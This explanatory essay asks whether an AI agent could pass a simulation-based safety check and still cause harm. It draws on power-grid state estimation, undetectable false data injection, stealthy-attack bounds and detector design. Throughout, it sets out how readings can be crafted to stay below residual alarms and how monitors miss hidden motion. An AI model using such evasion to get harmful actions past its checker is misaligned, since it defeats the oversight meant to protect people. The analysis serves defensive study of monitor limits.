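# Can a Capable Agent Pass a Simulation-Based Safety Check and Still Cause Harm?

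## How a model is used to check reports and actions

A simulation-based safety check uses a mathematical model of part of the world to decide whether to trust a machine's data or allow its proposed actions. Power grid operators run such checks every few minutes. Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions. The question is whether an agent that searches hard for whatever best serves its goal could pass the check and still do harm.

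The checker is the system that accepts or rejects reports and actions, and its model is the description it relies on to do so. A report is data about the present state of the world, such as a meter reading. An action is a proposed change to the world, such as a new output level for a generator.

The checker checks a report by comparing it with the other reports and with the model, because readings that are physically impossible together cannot all be right. It checks an action by running the model forward from the present and examining the predicted result. The simulation's starting state comes from reports, so an action check can be no more reliable than the report check before it.

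### From the meters to the control room

On a power grid, meters in substations measure voltages, the power flowing along lines, and the power entering or leaving the network at each bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Telemetry carries the readings to a control centre, where software called a state estimator infers the condition of the whole grid from these many imperfect measurements. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), guidance from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, states that the estimator's purpose is to supply a consistent starting case for other programs.

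Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from the estimated state of the grid. Contingency analysis then uses that estimate to simulate the grid after each of many possible equipment failures. The last step is dispatch, the choice of how much each generator should produce.

In this chain, bad-data detection checks reports. Contingency analysis tests whether the grid would survive a failure. It can be run on the grid as it stands or on a set of generator outputs proposed by dispatch software, and in the second case it checks an action.

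MISO's *Synchrophasor Data and State Estimation* (2015), a set of slides from the operator of a grid covering parts of 15 US states and a Canadian province, lists a model with 54,433 buses. The estimator started every 60 seconds and took about 17 seconds to solve. A full contingency run of 12,000 simulated failures started every four minutes and took about three minutes. At PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, the estimator runs about once a minute and the contingency simulation runs every one to two minutes, according to PJM's *Manual 12* (2026). PJM's automatic generation control, which corrects small imbalances between supply and demand, runs every two seconds, so many small adjustments take effect between one simulation and the next.

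### The measurement model and the alarm

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between the readings and the grid as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings. The list x holds the n state variables, from which the model can calculate all the other quantities. In the simplest grid model these are voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at each bus is ahead of or behind a reference. H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and each row gives the reading that one meter would show, without error, for any given state. The list e holds the m measurement errors. There must be at least as many readings as state variables, and checking the readings requires extra ones, because if the two numbers were equal, some state would fit any set of readings perfectly, even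 false ones.

H contains the checker's model. In the linear model, the power on an ordinary line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current. The row of H for a meter on that line therefore encodes the line's reactance and the two buses it joins. If somebody entered the wrong reactance, or if the database lists a tripped line as in service, H is wrong and so is everything calculated from it.

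Engineers call this linear version the DC model, although it describes alternating current. It makes flows proportional to differences in angle and leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The nonlinear AC model includes reactive power and voltage magnitudes, which makes it more accurate, but its calculation is slower and sometimes fails to reach a solution.

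The estimator looks for the state that best explains all the readings together. For any candidate state, H gives the readings that the meters ought to show. The estimator takes the gap between each of those and the actual reading, squares it, and divides by the variance of that meter's error, so that accurate meters count for more. It adds up the results and picks the state with the smallest total. The name for this is weighted least squares, and x̂ denotes the chosen state. What remains is the residual,

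r = z − Hx̂

the difference between the measurements received and those that the estimated state implies.

Meters always err a little, so the checker needs a rule for deciding when a residual is too large. Under the standard rule, the checker divides each component of the residual by its meter's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up to get a total, J. If the model is right and the meter errors are independent and follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a known spread, J follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. It has m − n degrees of freedom rather than m because the estimator has already adjusted n quantities to make the fit as good as possible.

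The operator then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1 per cent, and looks up the threshold, which is the value that J would exceed only that often through ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues state the result for the plain squared length of the residual, which is strictly correct only if every meter's error has a variance of one. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) includes the scaling for error variance, and explains that the test ignores unusually small values of J because bad data normally make the residual larger.

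Suppose two meters, one at each end of a line with negligible losses, read 100 and 104 megawatts when they should show the same flow. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is 102 megawatts and the residuals are −2 and +2. If each meter's standard deviation is 1 megawatt, J is 4 + 4 = 8, with one degree of freedom (two readings, one unknown). This exceeds the threshold of about 6.6 for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so the check raises an alarm. If the standard deviation is 2 megawatts, J falls to 2 and the same readings pass. The result therefore depends on the meters' assumed accuracy as well as their readings.

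The 1 per cent applies only to honest data. How often the test would miss a falsified reading depends on what the falsifier sends.

An alarm also doesn't show which reading is wrong. In the example, the two residuals are equally large, so only a third meter could identify the faulty reading. On a grid with plenty of surplus readings, software can usually identify it. The commercial program documented in Oracle's *Bad Data Detection* tests all the measurements together by default and examines them individually only if that test fails. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which presents an open-source package for state estimation, describes the usual method, which is to scale each residual, find the largest, and delete the corresponding measurement if that residual exceeds a set limit. Liu and colleagues trace the method to a procedure published in 1970 that deleted one suspect measurement at a time and repeated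 the estimate until the test passed.

Cruder checks come before and after the statistical ones. A lecture on state estimation from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, describes testing the raw readings against Kirchhoff's laws (what flows into a junction must flow out of it) before they reach the estimator. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a US national laboratory's review of control-room practice, reports that operators use the same check as a rule of thumb when they scan their displays.

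### From an accepted picture to an approved action

Once the estimator has a solution, the control centre checks what could go wrong next. It applies the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. European Union law requires the elements still in operation after a failure to be able to accommodate the new situation without breaking the limits for secure operation. The same law defines contingency analysis as a computer simulation of the failures on a prepared list.

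Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic grid used for training. Three parallel lines connect two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70 per cent of their safe limit. An operator can see that if one of these two failed, the other would carry about 140 per cent of its limit and trip, and other lines might follow. In the simulation, the overload is 34.8 per cent, close to the estimated 40 per cent. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the grid already breaks the N-1 rule, so the operator has to act before anything fails.

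The list of failures to simulate is a matter of judgement. According to Anderson and colleagues, control centres in practice include equipment above 99 kilovolts, generators of at least 50 megawatts, and credible double failures, such as the loss of two lines that share a tower. Li and Hedman (2018) leave out all multiple failures because they consider them improbable, and describe this as normal in the industry. A combination of failures that is not on the list is not simulated, however much damage it would do.

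Li and Hedman also study the dispatch step, using a procedure they built to imitate industrial practice. The contingency simulation identifies the lines that are overloaded or would become so after a failure. The dispatch program then searches for the cheapest set of generator outputs that respects the limits on those lines. This program is an optimizer, and it uses a coarse linear model of the grid because the nonlinear version is too hard to solve in the time available. The procedure therefore checks the proposed outputs against a more accurate model than the optimizer used, by running them through the AC simulation with the same list of failures as before.

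Li and Hedman note that operators must still approve a dispatch solution before any signal goes to the generators. At PJM, the program presents several solutions and the dispatchers select one. The dispatch programs in use are also built to always return a solution. If none satisfies every limit, the program returns one that breaks some of them and identifies those limits for the operators. When operators devise their own remedy, such as switching a line or starting a generator, they test it against the current state of the grid and then against other failures, and submit it to the regional coordinator for approval. Anderson and colleagues add that operators can fully simulate the plan only if they have enough time and suitable tools.

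### The same arrangement around an AI agent

The AI version replaces much of this human judgement with an automatic gatekeeper. When an agent proposes an action, the gatekeeper simulates the consequences in a model of the world and blocks the action if the predicted result breaks a safety rule. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would add a proof that the agent's behaviour satisfies the rule within the model. The closest equivalent on the grid is an operator who simulates a remedy before carrying it out. But the gatekeeper has only its model, data and rule to go on, while on the grid a trained person usually proposes the action, decides whether to take it, or does both, and can reject a plan that looks odd even though every number is within bounds.

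An agent can pass such a check and still do harm if the reports are false, the model is wrong, or the safety rule doesn't cover the harm.

If the reports are false, the checker simulates the grid in the wrong state, and an action that is safe in the simulation may overload a line in the real grid. Contingency analysis does not protect against this because it starts from the estimator's output. Bad-data detection can catch false readings only if they increase the residual, and *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) points out that certain changes to the readings do not affect the residual.

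A wrong model can mislead the checker even when every meter reading is accurate. The KTH lecture lists a correct model of the grid's layout among the strong assumptions of state estimation, and MISO counted inaccurate line and transformer parameters among its estimator's challenges. Simulations also differ from the real grid because they leave some things out by design. Anderson and colleagues explain that real-time contingency analysis calculates only the steady condition after a failure. It assumes the grid reaches that condition, but the loss of a large generator can set off swings that split the system or trip more units.

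Finally, the safety rule may not cover the harm in question. Cutting off customers is a recognised emergency measure for bringing an overloaded grid back within its limits. A check that covers only line loadings and voltages would pass this measure, correctly by its own rule, even as whole districts lost power. Human operators use it only as a last resort because they know the harm it does to customers, which the limits don't take into account.

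False reports and wrong models are hard to tell apart, even in an ordinary control room. A large residual shows that the readings and the model disagree, but either could be wrong. A broken meter can set off the same alarm as a mistaken entry in the line database. An incomplete rule is a separate problem from the two considered here, because a checker with perfect data and a perfect model would still have it.

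## What a consistency check cannot detect

Bad-data detection works when false readings contradict one another or the model. In 2009 Liu and colleagues proved that some false readings do neither, and they published an extended version of the proof in 2011. They studied deliberate attacks, but the result is a property of the check, so it holds whatever causes the false readings.

The proof starts from the formula for the estimated state. When the model is linear, weighted least squares has an exact solution:

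x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a square table whose diagonal lists the reciprocal of each meter's error variance. The symbol ᵀ means that rows become columns, and ⁻¹ means the inverse, which is the equivalent of division for tables of numbers.

Now add an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. H converts a state into the readings that go with it, so Hc is the change that accurate meters would show if the state of the grid really had changed by c. Two lines of algebra give the new estimate and the new residual:

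(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

In the first line, everything in front of c cancels, so the estimate moves by exactly c. In the second, the readings implied by the estimate change by Hc, as do the actual readings, so the residual does not change.

The alarm depends on the readings only through the residual, so J, the total that the checker compares with its threshold, doesn't change either. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it would increase alarms equally for falsified and genuine readings. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, readings with an error of this form set off the alarm 1 per cent of the time.

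Replacing the residual test with a cleverer calculation on the same data does not help either. The false readings are exactly what untampered meters would send if the grid were in state x + c, where x is the true state. Someone who has only the readings and H therefore cannot tell whether the grid is in state x or x + c. To tell them apart, the checker needs other information, such as a demand forecast that makes one state far more likely than the other.

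Engineers already knew part of this. Liu and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Wu and Liu on mistakes in the recorded layout of a grid that the residual test could not detect. Engineers had also developed methods for handling bad readings that are consistent with one another, where deleting the meter with the largest residual often removes the wrong one. These methods are better at identifying which readings are bad, but Liu and colleagues point out that they all rely on the same residual test to detect that any are bad, so they also miss errors that don't change the residual.

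### Three meters that agree

Such an error can occur without an attacker. Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, its true value is 100, and each meter has an error variance of 1. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, so the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is 5.99.

If the meters read 100, 101 and 108, the best estimate is their average, 103. The residuals are −3, −2 and +5, and their squares add up to 38. The alarm sounds, the software deletes the reading of 108, and the other two agree well enough to pass.

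Now suppose a technician has calibrated all three meters against the same faulty instrument, and they read 107, 108 and 109. The average is 108, the residuals are −1, 0 and +1, and their squares add up to 2, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Correctly calibrated meters would exceed a total of 2 about 37 per cent of the time, so the total is not unusual, even though the estimate is wrong by eight standard deviations of a single meter.

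Here H is a column of three ones, since each meter should show the quantity itself, and c is 8. Errors of the form Hc shift all three readings by the same amount, so one accurate meter would be enough to set off the alarm. But the final estimate might still be wrong. If two meters read 108 and the accurate one reads 100, the average is about 105.3 and the squared residuals add up to about 42.7, far above the threshold. The accurate meter has the largest residual, so the software deletes its reading. The remaining two agree perfectly, and the estimate becomes 108.

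A theorem in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) explains both outcomes. If there is no random noise, a checker can always identify the faulty meters when they number fewer than half the smallest number of readings that an undetectable error must change. In this example that smallest number is three, so the checker can be sure of identifying one bad meter but not two. With only two meters on the quantity, the smallest undetectable error changes two readings, so the checker can't be sure of identifying even one bad meter.

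The same authors prove the converse of the result on false readings: without noise, a check on a single set of readings misses only errors of the form Hc. In a grid with many surplus meters, these are a vanishingly small part of all possible errors, so independent faults will almost never combine to produce one. A shared cause can produce one, as the faulty calibration did. A deliberate search for readings that pass can also produce one, because the check rules out all other errors.

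### What a falsifier would need

Liu and colleagues attach three conditions to their result, and they consider each of them hard to meet.

The falsifier must know the grid's current configuration, which determines H. The configuration changes often, through planned daily maintenance and unexpected equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has an up-to-date record. Power companies restrict physical access to their control centres. An error calculated from last week's H generally leaves a residual if a line near the affected meters has since gone out of service.

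The falsifier must also control the relevant meters, many of which are in fenced and locked substations, or change their readings on the way to the estimator. Changing one reading is rarely enough, because a real change in the state would show up on several meters, and any correct reading left in place would contradict the false ones. Liu and colleagues prove that if there are m − n surplus readings, control of more than m − n meters always makes some undetectable error possible. In the example above, m − n is two, so the guarantee requires control of all three meters. With fewer meters, whether an undetectable error is possible depends on which ones the falsifier controls. Even when one is possible, it may not be the error the falsifier wants.

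Assuming a linear model also limits the result. Large grids depart noticeably from the linear DC model, and Liu and colleagues accept that false data built on it may have a limited effect on such grids.

They add that experienced operators might notice something odd in an estimate that the software has accepted. They conclude that real-world constraints "strictly" limit such attacks, which in 2011 posed no immediate threat.

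### The limit in the AC model

The AC model replaces Hx with a nonlinear function, h(x), so the cancellation in the proof no longer works. Jin, Lavaei and Johansson (2018), in *Power Grid AC-Based State Estimation*, report that an AC check easily catches false data built on the linear model. In a toy case where a meter shows the square of a state variable, the reading rises by 21 when the variable goes from 10 to 11, but by 41 when it goes from 20 to 21. The change in the readings needed to fake a given change in the state therefore depends on the grid's state at the time, whereas in the linear model it is always the same. A falsifier has to know that state as well.

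The grid's layout can also help the defender. In *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, Hug and Giampapa (2012) count buses with no generator or customer among the strengths of AC estimation. The flows at such a bus must balance, and nobody can falsify this remotely because it is a fact about the grid, not a meter reading.

These features make undetectable errors harder to find but do not eliminate them. Jin and colleagues' definition of a stealthy error covers both models. An error is stealthy if, without noise, the falsified readings equal those that some other state would produce. Any such error leaves a perfect fit, however complicated the equations are.

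Xiao and Weng (2026) describe this geometrically in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. A list of m readings is a point in m-dimensional space. The readings that the AC equations allow, across all possible states, form a curved surface in that space, which Xiao and Weng call the measurement manifold. If all meters are equally accurate, J is proportional to the squared distance from the actual readings to the nearest point on that surface.

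For the three meters above, the space has three dimensions and the surface is the straight line where all the readings are equal. The readings 100, 101 and 108 are far from this line, at a squared distance of 38. The readings 107, 108 and 109 are close to it, but far along it from the true point. The check measures only the distance to the line, so it cannot show whether the nearest point on the line is the right one.

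Xiao and Weng conclude that readings close enough to the surface will pass, whatever produced them. They say the same of detectors that learn from past data what consistent readings look like, since those also measure how far readings are from a surface. Both conclusions follow almost directly from how such detectors work. Their more consequential claim is that an attacker can exploit this limit without detailed knowledge of the grid's layout and line parameters. Liu and colleagues had treated the secrecy of that information as one of the main practical barriers to an attack. If Xiao and Weng are right, a utility should not count on secrecy to stop attackers from making false data consistent. An attacker would still need access to meter readings to change them.

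### Systems that change over time

The discussion so far covers readings from a single moment, but a checker can also test whether successive readings are consistent with each other. Generator rotors are too heavy to change angle instantly, so a false state that is consistent at one moment may be impossible given the state before it.

Pasqualetti and colleagues call a checker that treats each set of readings separately a static monitor, and give bad-data detection as an example. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the state changes over time. The difference is greatest when an attacker interferes with the physical system instead of its meters. They prove that a static monitor cannot detect this kind of interference. If somebody changes the load on a grid, the state changes, the meters correctly report the new state, and the readings agree with one another. A dynamic monitor may detect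 that the known inputs don't account for the change.

Dynamic monitors have a limit of their own. In slightly simplified form, the model that Pasqualetti and colleagues use is

ẋ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and y is the list of readings. A describes how the state evolves when left alone, and C converts the state into readings, as H did before. The unknown input u is the attack, which acts on the physical system through B and on the readings through D.

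An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings at every moment without an attack, from some starting state. Because the model is linear, the difference between the attacked motion and this attack-free motion also obeys the equations, and its readings are always zero. Control engineers call internal motion that produces zero output the system's zero dynamics. The theorem is that, without noise, an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics.

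For example, suppose two connected water tanks have a single sensor that measures the total amount of water in both. If a pump moves water from one tank to the other, the total stays constant, so the reading doesn't change even when the second tank is about to overflow. No record of these readings, however long, would reveal the problem. A sensor on either tank would reveal it immediately.

The motion that a check misses can be large. *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2015) describes a model of a small grid with three generators, where the monitor watches only one of them. Certain changes in demand elsewhere in the grid make the other two generators unstable while the first runs normally. The example relies on very sparse monitoring, and real control centres watch more than one generator, but it shows that a disturbance can be large enough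 to matter and never show up in what the checker measures.

An attack is much harder to hide from a dynamic monitor than from a static one, because it has to be consistent with the physics at every instant. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) reports one type of attack that a dynamic monitor always detects if it has an exact measurement of one voltage angle or one generator's rotor angle. No real instrument is exact, so this result may not hold in practice. A monitor can also be too slow. An estimator that runs once a minute, as MISO's does, misses swings that last a few seconds.

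A checker can send a secret test signal into the system and look for the response. This detects an attacker who replays recorded normal readings, because the recording doesn't contain the response to the new signal, but it doesn't detect the attacks in the theorem. In a linear system the effects of different inputs add up, so the expected response to the test signal appears in the readings while the hidden motion continues. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack stays undetectable whatever the test signal is, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

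Their model otherwise assumes an attacker who knows all the equations and the full state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. These assumptions are sensible for proving what a monitor can guarantee, but they are a poor description of any actual intruder. The model also leaves out noise, which gives an attacker more room to avoid detection, as Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) point out in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*.

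### From an undetectable error to a harmful one

The theorems show that undetectable errors exist. Whether anyone or anything can cause one depends on who can alter which readings or inputs, and on what they know. In the algebra, c can be any list of numbers, but the meters a falsifier can alter on a real grid may allow only a few of these lists, or none.

An undetectable error does not necessarily do damage. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts. If it carries 60 and the estimate is 8 too low, the operator sees 52 and has no reason to act at either level. If it carries 104, the same error leads the operator to see 96 and leave an overloaded line in service. An estimate that is 8 too high may lead the operator to pay for a more expensive set of generator outputs to relieve a line that was within its limit. The residual is the same in all these cases. The harm depends on how close the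 grid is to its limits and on how the dispatch software and the operators use the estimate.

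## How much harm can stay below the alarm threshold

Unlike the undetectable errors in the last section, most interference leaves a trace in the readings, but noise makes it hard to recognise. Suppose a meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and the alarm sounds when a reading is more than 2.33 megawatts above the expected value. Unfalsified readings set it off 1 per cent of the time. A falsification that adds 1 megawatt sets it off about 9 per cent of the time, and one that adds 3 megawatts about 75 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 megawatts catches 26 per cent of the 1-megawatt falsifications, but raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent.

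Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) point out in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* that normally distributed noise has no maximum, so any threshold will produce some false alarms. A falsifier who keeps every residual below the threshold also eliminates these false alarms, and an operator might notice that they have stopped.

A proof that one detector misses an attack is weak evidence that the attack is well hidden. Hashemi and colleagues consider a falsifier who only has to keep the alarm sounding as often as usual. The residuals that set it off can then be any size, so the attack could in principle drive the system into any state. But anyone who looked at the size of those residuals would notice the attack at once. A bound on harm that holds for every possible detector is more informative, because no better analysis of the same readings can invalidate it.

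### Altered commands

Bai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for altered actions. In their framework, a controller sends commands to a physical system and receives meter readings back. An attacker replaces the commands on the way, while the meters remain honest. The system follows

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

where k numbers the time steps, x is the state, u the command and y the list of readings. The random terms w and v are disturbances to the system and errors in the meters. The controller tracks the state with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next readings from the model and then corrects its estimate when they arrive. Because the filter assumes that the system received the original commands, altered ones make its predictions wrong. The attacker knows the equations, the statistics of the noise and the intended commands, but cannot see the noise itself.

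The controller has to decide whether its readings come from the normal system or the altered one. This is harder the more alike the two sets of possible readings are. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p₁‖p₀) = ∫ p₁(y) ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)] dy

where p₀ is the probability density of the readings in normal operation and p₁ is their density under attack. The ratio p₁/p₀ shows how many times more likely a given reading is under attack than in normal operation. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio while an attack is going on, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If an attack shifts a normally distributed reading by a standard deviations, the divergence is a²/2. A shift of one standard deviation thus has a divergence of 0.5, and a shift of 0.14 has a divergence of about 0.01.

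Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. They call it ε-stealthy if, for every detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level, the probability of a false alarm eventually falls no faster than exp(−εk), where k is the number of observations. A small ε means evidence of an attack builds up slowly.

Under the Chernoff-Stein lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, the best achievable false-alarm probability for a fixed miss rate shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the divergence per observation. An ε-stealthy attack must therefore keep its long-run average divergence per time step at or below ε.

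Bai and colleagues also show that part of the divergence comes from changes in the distribution of individual residuals, and the rest from correlation between successive residuals, which are independent in normal operation. A chi-square test that examines each residual separately does not measure that correlation.

### Detection time and the largest error

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long a defender has to wait. At ε = 0.01, the false-alarm probability falls to 1 per cent when exp(−0.01k) = 0.01, which gives k = ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 observations. That takes 7 hours and 40 minutes at one observation a minute, or about 15 minutes at one every two seconds if each observation carries as much evidence. Each further tenfold reduction in the false-alarm probability takes another 230 observations.

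The lemma describes long records, and at this length the number of observations needed still depends on the chosen miss rate. For a steady shift of 0.14 standard deviations in a single reading, an exact calculation gives about 790 observations if the defender accepts missing 5 per cent of attacks, and about 270 if the defender accepts missing half. These figures assume that the defender knows how the attack would change the readings. A detector that looks for many kinds of attack at once usually needs more observations.

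To stay hidden for longer, an attacker needs a smaller ε, which lowers the maximum error the attack can cause. Bai and colleagues measure this error as the long-run average of the squared difference between the predicted and true readings, scaled by the normal variance of the residuals. At ε = 0, the attack cannot add any error. As ε increases from zero, the maximum error first rises steeply, roughly with the square root of ε, and becomes nearly linear for large ε.

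For a system with one meter, ε = 0.01 lets the attack add a mean squared error of at most 21 per cent of the residual's normal variance. Raising ε to 0.04 roughly doubles that limit, to about 45 per cent, but cuts the estimated detection time by about three quarters, from roughly 460 observations to 115.

In some systems an attack can reach this limit, while in others the largest possible error may be smaller. The limit is no higher for an attacker who knows the system's state as well as the intended commands, so keeping the state secret does not help the defender in the worst case.

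The result for ε = 0 depends on an assumption that excludes systems with hidden motion, such as the two water tanks with a single sensor.

A defender may prefer to start from a given amount of harm and ask how detectable an attack must be to cause it. In *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, Fang and Zhu (2020) set a minimum distortion of the system's state and calculate the smallest divergence at which an attack could cause it, for a stable linear system with one state variable and normally distributed noise. A larger distortion is generally easier to detect, because the readings depend on the state. The bound of Bai and colleagues can also be used this way. In the one-meter system, an added error equal to the residual's normal variance requires an ε of at least 0.15, which gives a detection time of roughly 30 observations.

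Fang and Zhu also find that an attacker who knows only how the system's outputs respond to its inputs could reach the limit in their model, so keeping the system's internal details secret is a weak defence here too.

### Detectors with memory

The bounds assume that the detector uses the whole record of readings. The residual test on a power grid judges each set of readings separately, so weak evidence never adds up. A common remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

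Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b)

Here r is the residual, and b is an allowance slightly larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation. The alarm sounds when the running total S exceeds a threshold. In normal operation the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. If b is 1, the threshold is 10 and every residual is 3, the total grows by 2 with each reading and sets off the alarm at the sixth. A test without memory that tolerates residuals of up to 4 would never raise an alarm on these readings.

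Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared detectors with and without memory, partly on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. The detector with memory caught all of the few simple attacks they tried, at a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent. They argue that such a result means little, because a capable attacker would adapt to the detector. If an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold always stays below the threshold, the detection rate is zero by definition.

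They therefore replaced the detection rate with the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, and plotted it against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less deviation. The average time between false alarms is also easier for an operator to interpret than a probability per decision, since one false alarm an hour means the same whether the detector makes ten decisions in that hour or ten thousand.

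In one test, an attacker falsified the level of a water tank. The plant normally stopped filling the tank at 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so a hidden deviation of 0.3 metres was enough to cause a spill. The detector with memory kept the deviation below 0.3 metres when its threshold allowed one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The detector without memory prevented a spill only at very low thresholds, which produced many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is approximate because Urbina and colleagues estimated the false-alarm times from eight hours of normal operation, and that interval corresponds to only about three alarms.

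A second test in the plant concerned the acidity of the water, which is harder to model. Whichever model the detector used, an undetected attack could eventually push the acidity past the level that damages the plant's equipment. The best model delayed this for more than five minutes, compared with less than three for the others, which left more time to respond.

The team also recorded network traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack a working utility, so they calculated how far an undetected falsification could have moved the recorded signals in ten minutes. Giving the detector memory again reduced the deviation. Predicting each signal partly from a closely correlated one reduced it further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

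The third setting was a simulation of the control that holds a power grid's frequency near 60 hertz, with the attacker altering commands instead of readings. The detector with memory did better except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of detector. A model that used both commands and readings allowed deviations about an order of magnitude smaller than one that predicted each reading from past readings alone.

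Altering commands undetected was harder than falsifying readings. An attacker who controls a meter can choose exactly what it reports, but a command's effect on the grid's frequency also depends on how much power consumers use next. Urbina and colleagues gave the simulated attacker perfect knowledge of future demand, so the results probably overstate what a real attacker could do.

Detectors with memory did better in all three settings, but most of the earlier studies the team surveyed had used detectors without it. The team could carry out attacks in every setting except real operation, where false alarms are most realistic, so the estimates of harm come from a small plant and from calculation.

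### A bias that grows slowly

An attacker can also add a bias to some of the meter readings and increase it gradually. A Kalman filter handles this poorly because it corrects its estimate towards the readings. The estimate absorbs part of the bias, and the residual shrinks again.

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, redesign the filter to make harmful biases easier to detect. Among all biases that would cause a given amount of harm, they find the one that produces the smallest divergence in the residual. They then adjust how strongly the filter corrects itself to make that smallest divergence as large as possible. The standard Kalman filter is the best choice when a bias first appears, but not later, after the estimate has had time to absorb the bias.

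The design was tested in a simulation of six rooms with five temperature sensors, four of which the attacker had compromised. Each detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The standard Kalman filter took 43.7 samples on average to detect a slowly growing bias, and the best of the new designs took 25.0.

Making a detector more sensitive to small biases also makes it more sensitive to errors in its model. When the true system differed from the model by 15 per cent, the new design's false-alarm rate rose to 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the standard filter. At a 20 per cent difference, the rates rose to 8 and 4 per cent. Detection also became slightly faster, but only because the residuals fluctuated more.

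### When the model is wrong

Model mismatch also weakens the argument that a patient defender will eventually detect the attack. Noise averages out over hundreds of observations, but a wrong parameter keeps pushing the residual in the same direction. If this push looks like an attack, waiting longer makes a false alarm more likely. To avoid that, the checker has to tolerate deviations as large as the model's errors would produce, and an attack that looks the same as those errors can then continue indefinitely. The 460 observations in the earlier example are enough only if the defender knows very accurately how the readings are distributed during normal operation.

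The assumption of normally distributed noise is easier to relax. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, assume only an upper limit on the variance of the noise and a condition that makes extreme values rare. They prove limits on both false alarms and missed attacks that hold after a finite number of observations, whereas the Chernoff-Stein lemma describes what happens as the record becomes infinitely long. However, their method still requires a known linear model, and the limit on missed attacks applies only to attacks above a minimum size. They explicitly exclude stealthy attackers who stay below the threshold and still cause serious damage, which is the case that matters most here.

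Most physical systems are nonlinear to some degree, and *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) extends the analysis to such systems. It defines ε differently: an attack is ε-stealthy if, for every detector, the probability of detecting the attack never exceeds the probability of a false alarm by more than ε. If ε is 0.05 and the false-alarm probability is 1 per cent, no detector has more than a 6 per cent chance of detecting the attack, however long it runs. This is stricter than the definition of Bai and colleagues, which allows a small constant divergence per step that eventually makes the attack detectable. The paper shows that attacks can meet the stricter definition in a large class of nonlinear systems, so in some systems waiting longer does not reliably expose an attack.

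Even when every assumption holds, the bound guarantees only that the best possible detector can detect, at a certain rate, attacks that cause more than a certain error. A control room that runs a weaker test may miss attacks that cause far larger errors.

### Estimation error and damage

The bound from Bai and colleagues applies to the error in the controller's estimate, not to the damage an attack can do. Their measure of error is a long-run average, so a ten-second error hardly changes it over a month, even if that error trips a generator. The measure also weights each error by how accurately the controller can normally predict the reading, so a dangerous error in a noisy reading may count for little.

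An action can also cause damage without causing any estimation error. If the controller itself sends a harmful command and the system carries it out, the filter predicts the result correctly and the residual stays normal. The bound therefore covers only commands that somebody has altered without the controller's knowledge, not harmful actions that an agent openly proposes.

False meter readings do damage less directly. In Hashemi and colleagues' model, a wrong estimate affects the physical system only when the controller bases its commands on it. They therefore measure an attack by the set of physical states it can cause. If the system is unstable without control and the attacker can rewrite every reading, both the estimation error and the physical state may grow without limit while no alarm sounds. In a stable system, neither grows without limit, but the states an attack can cause may still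 include dangerous ones.

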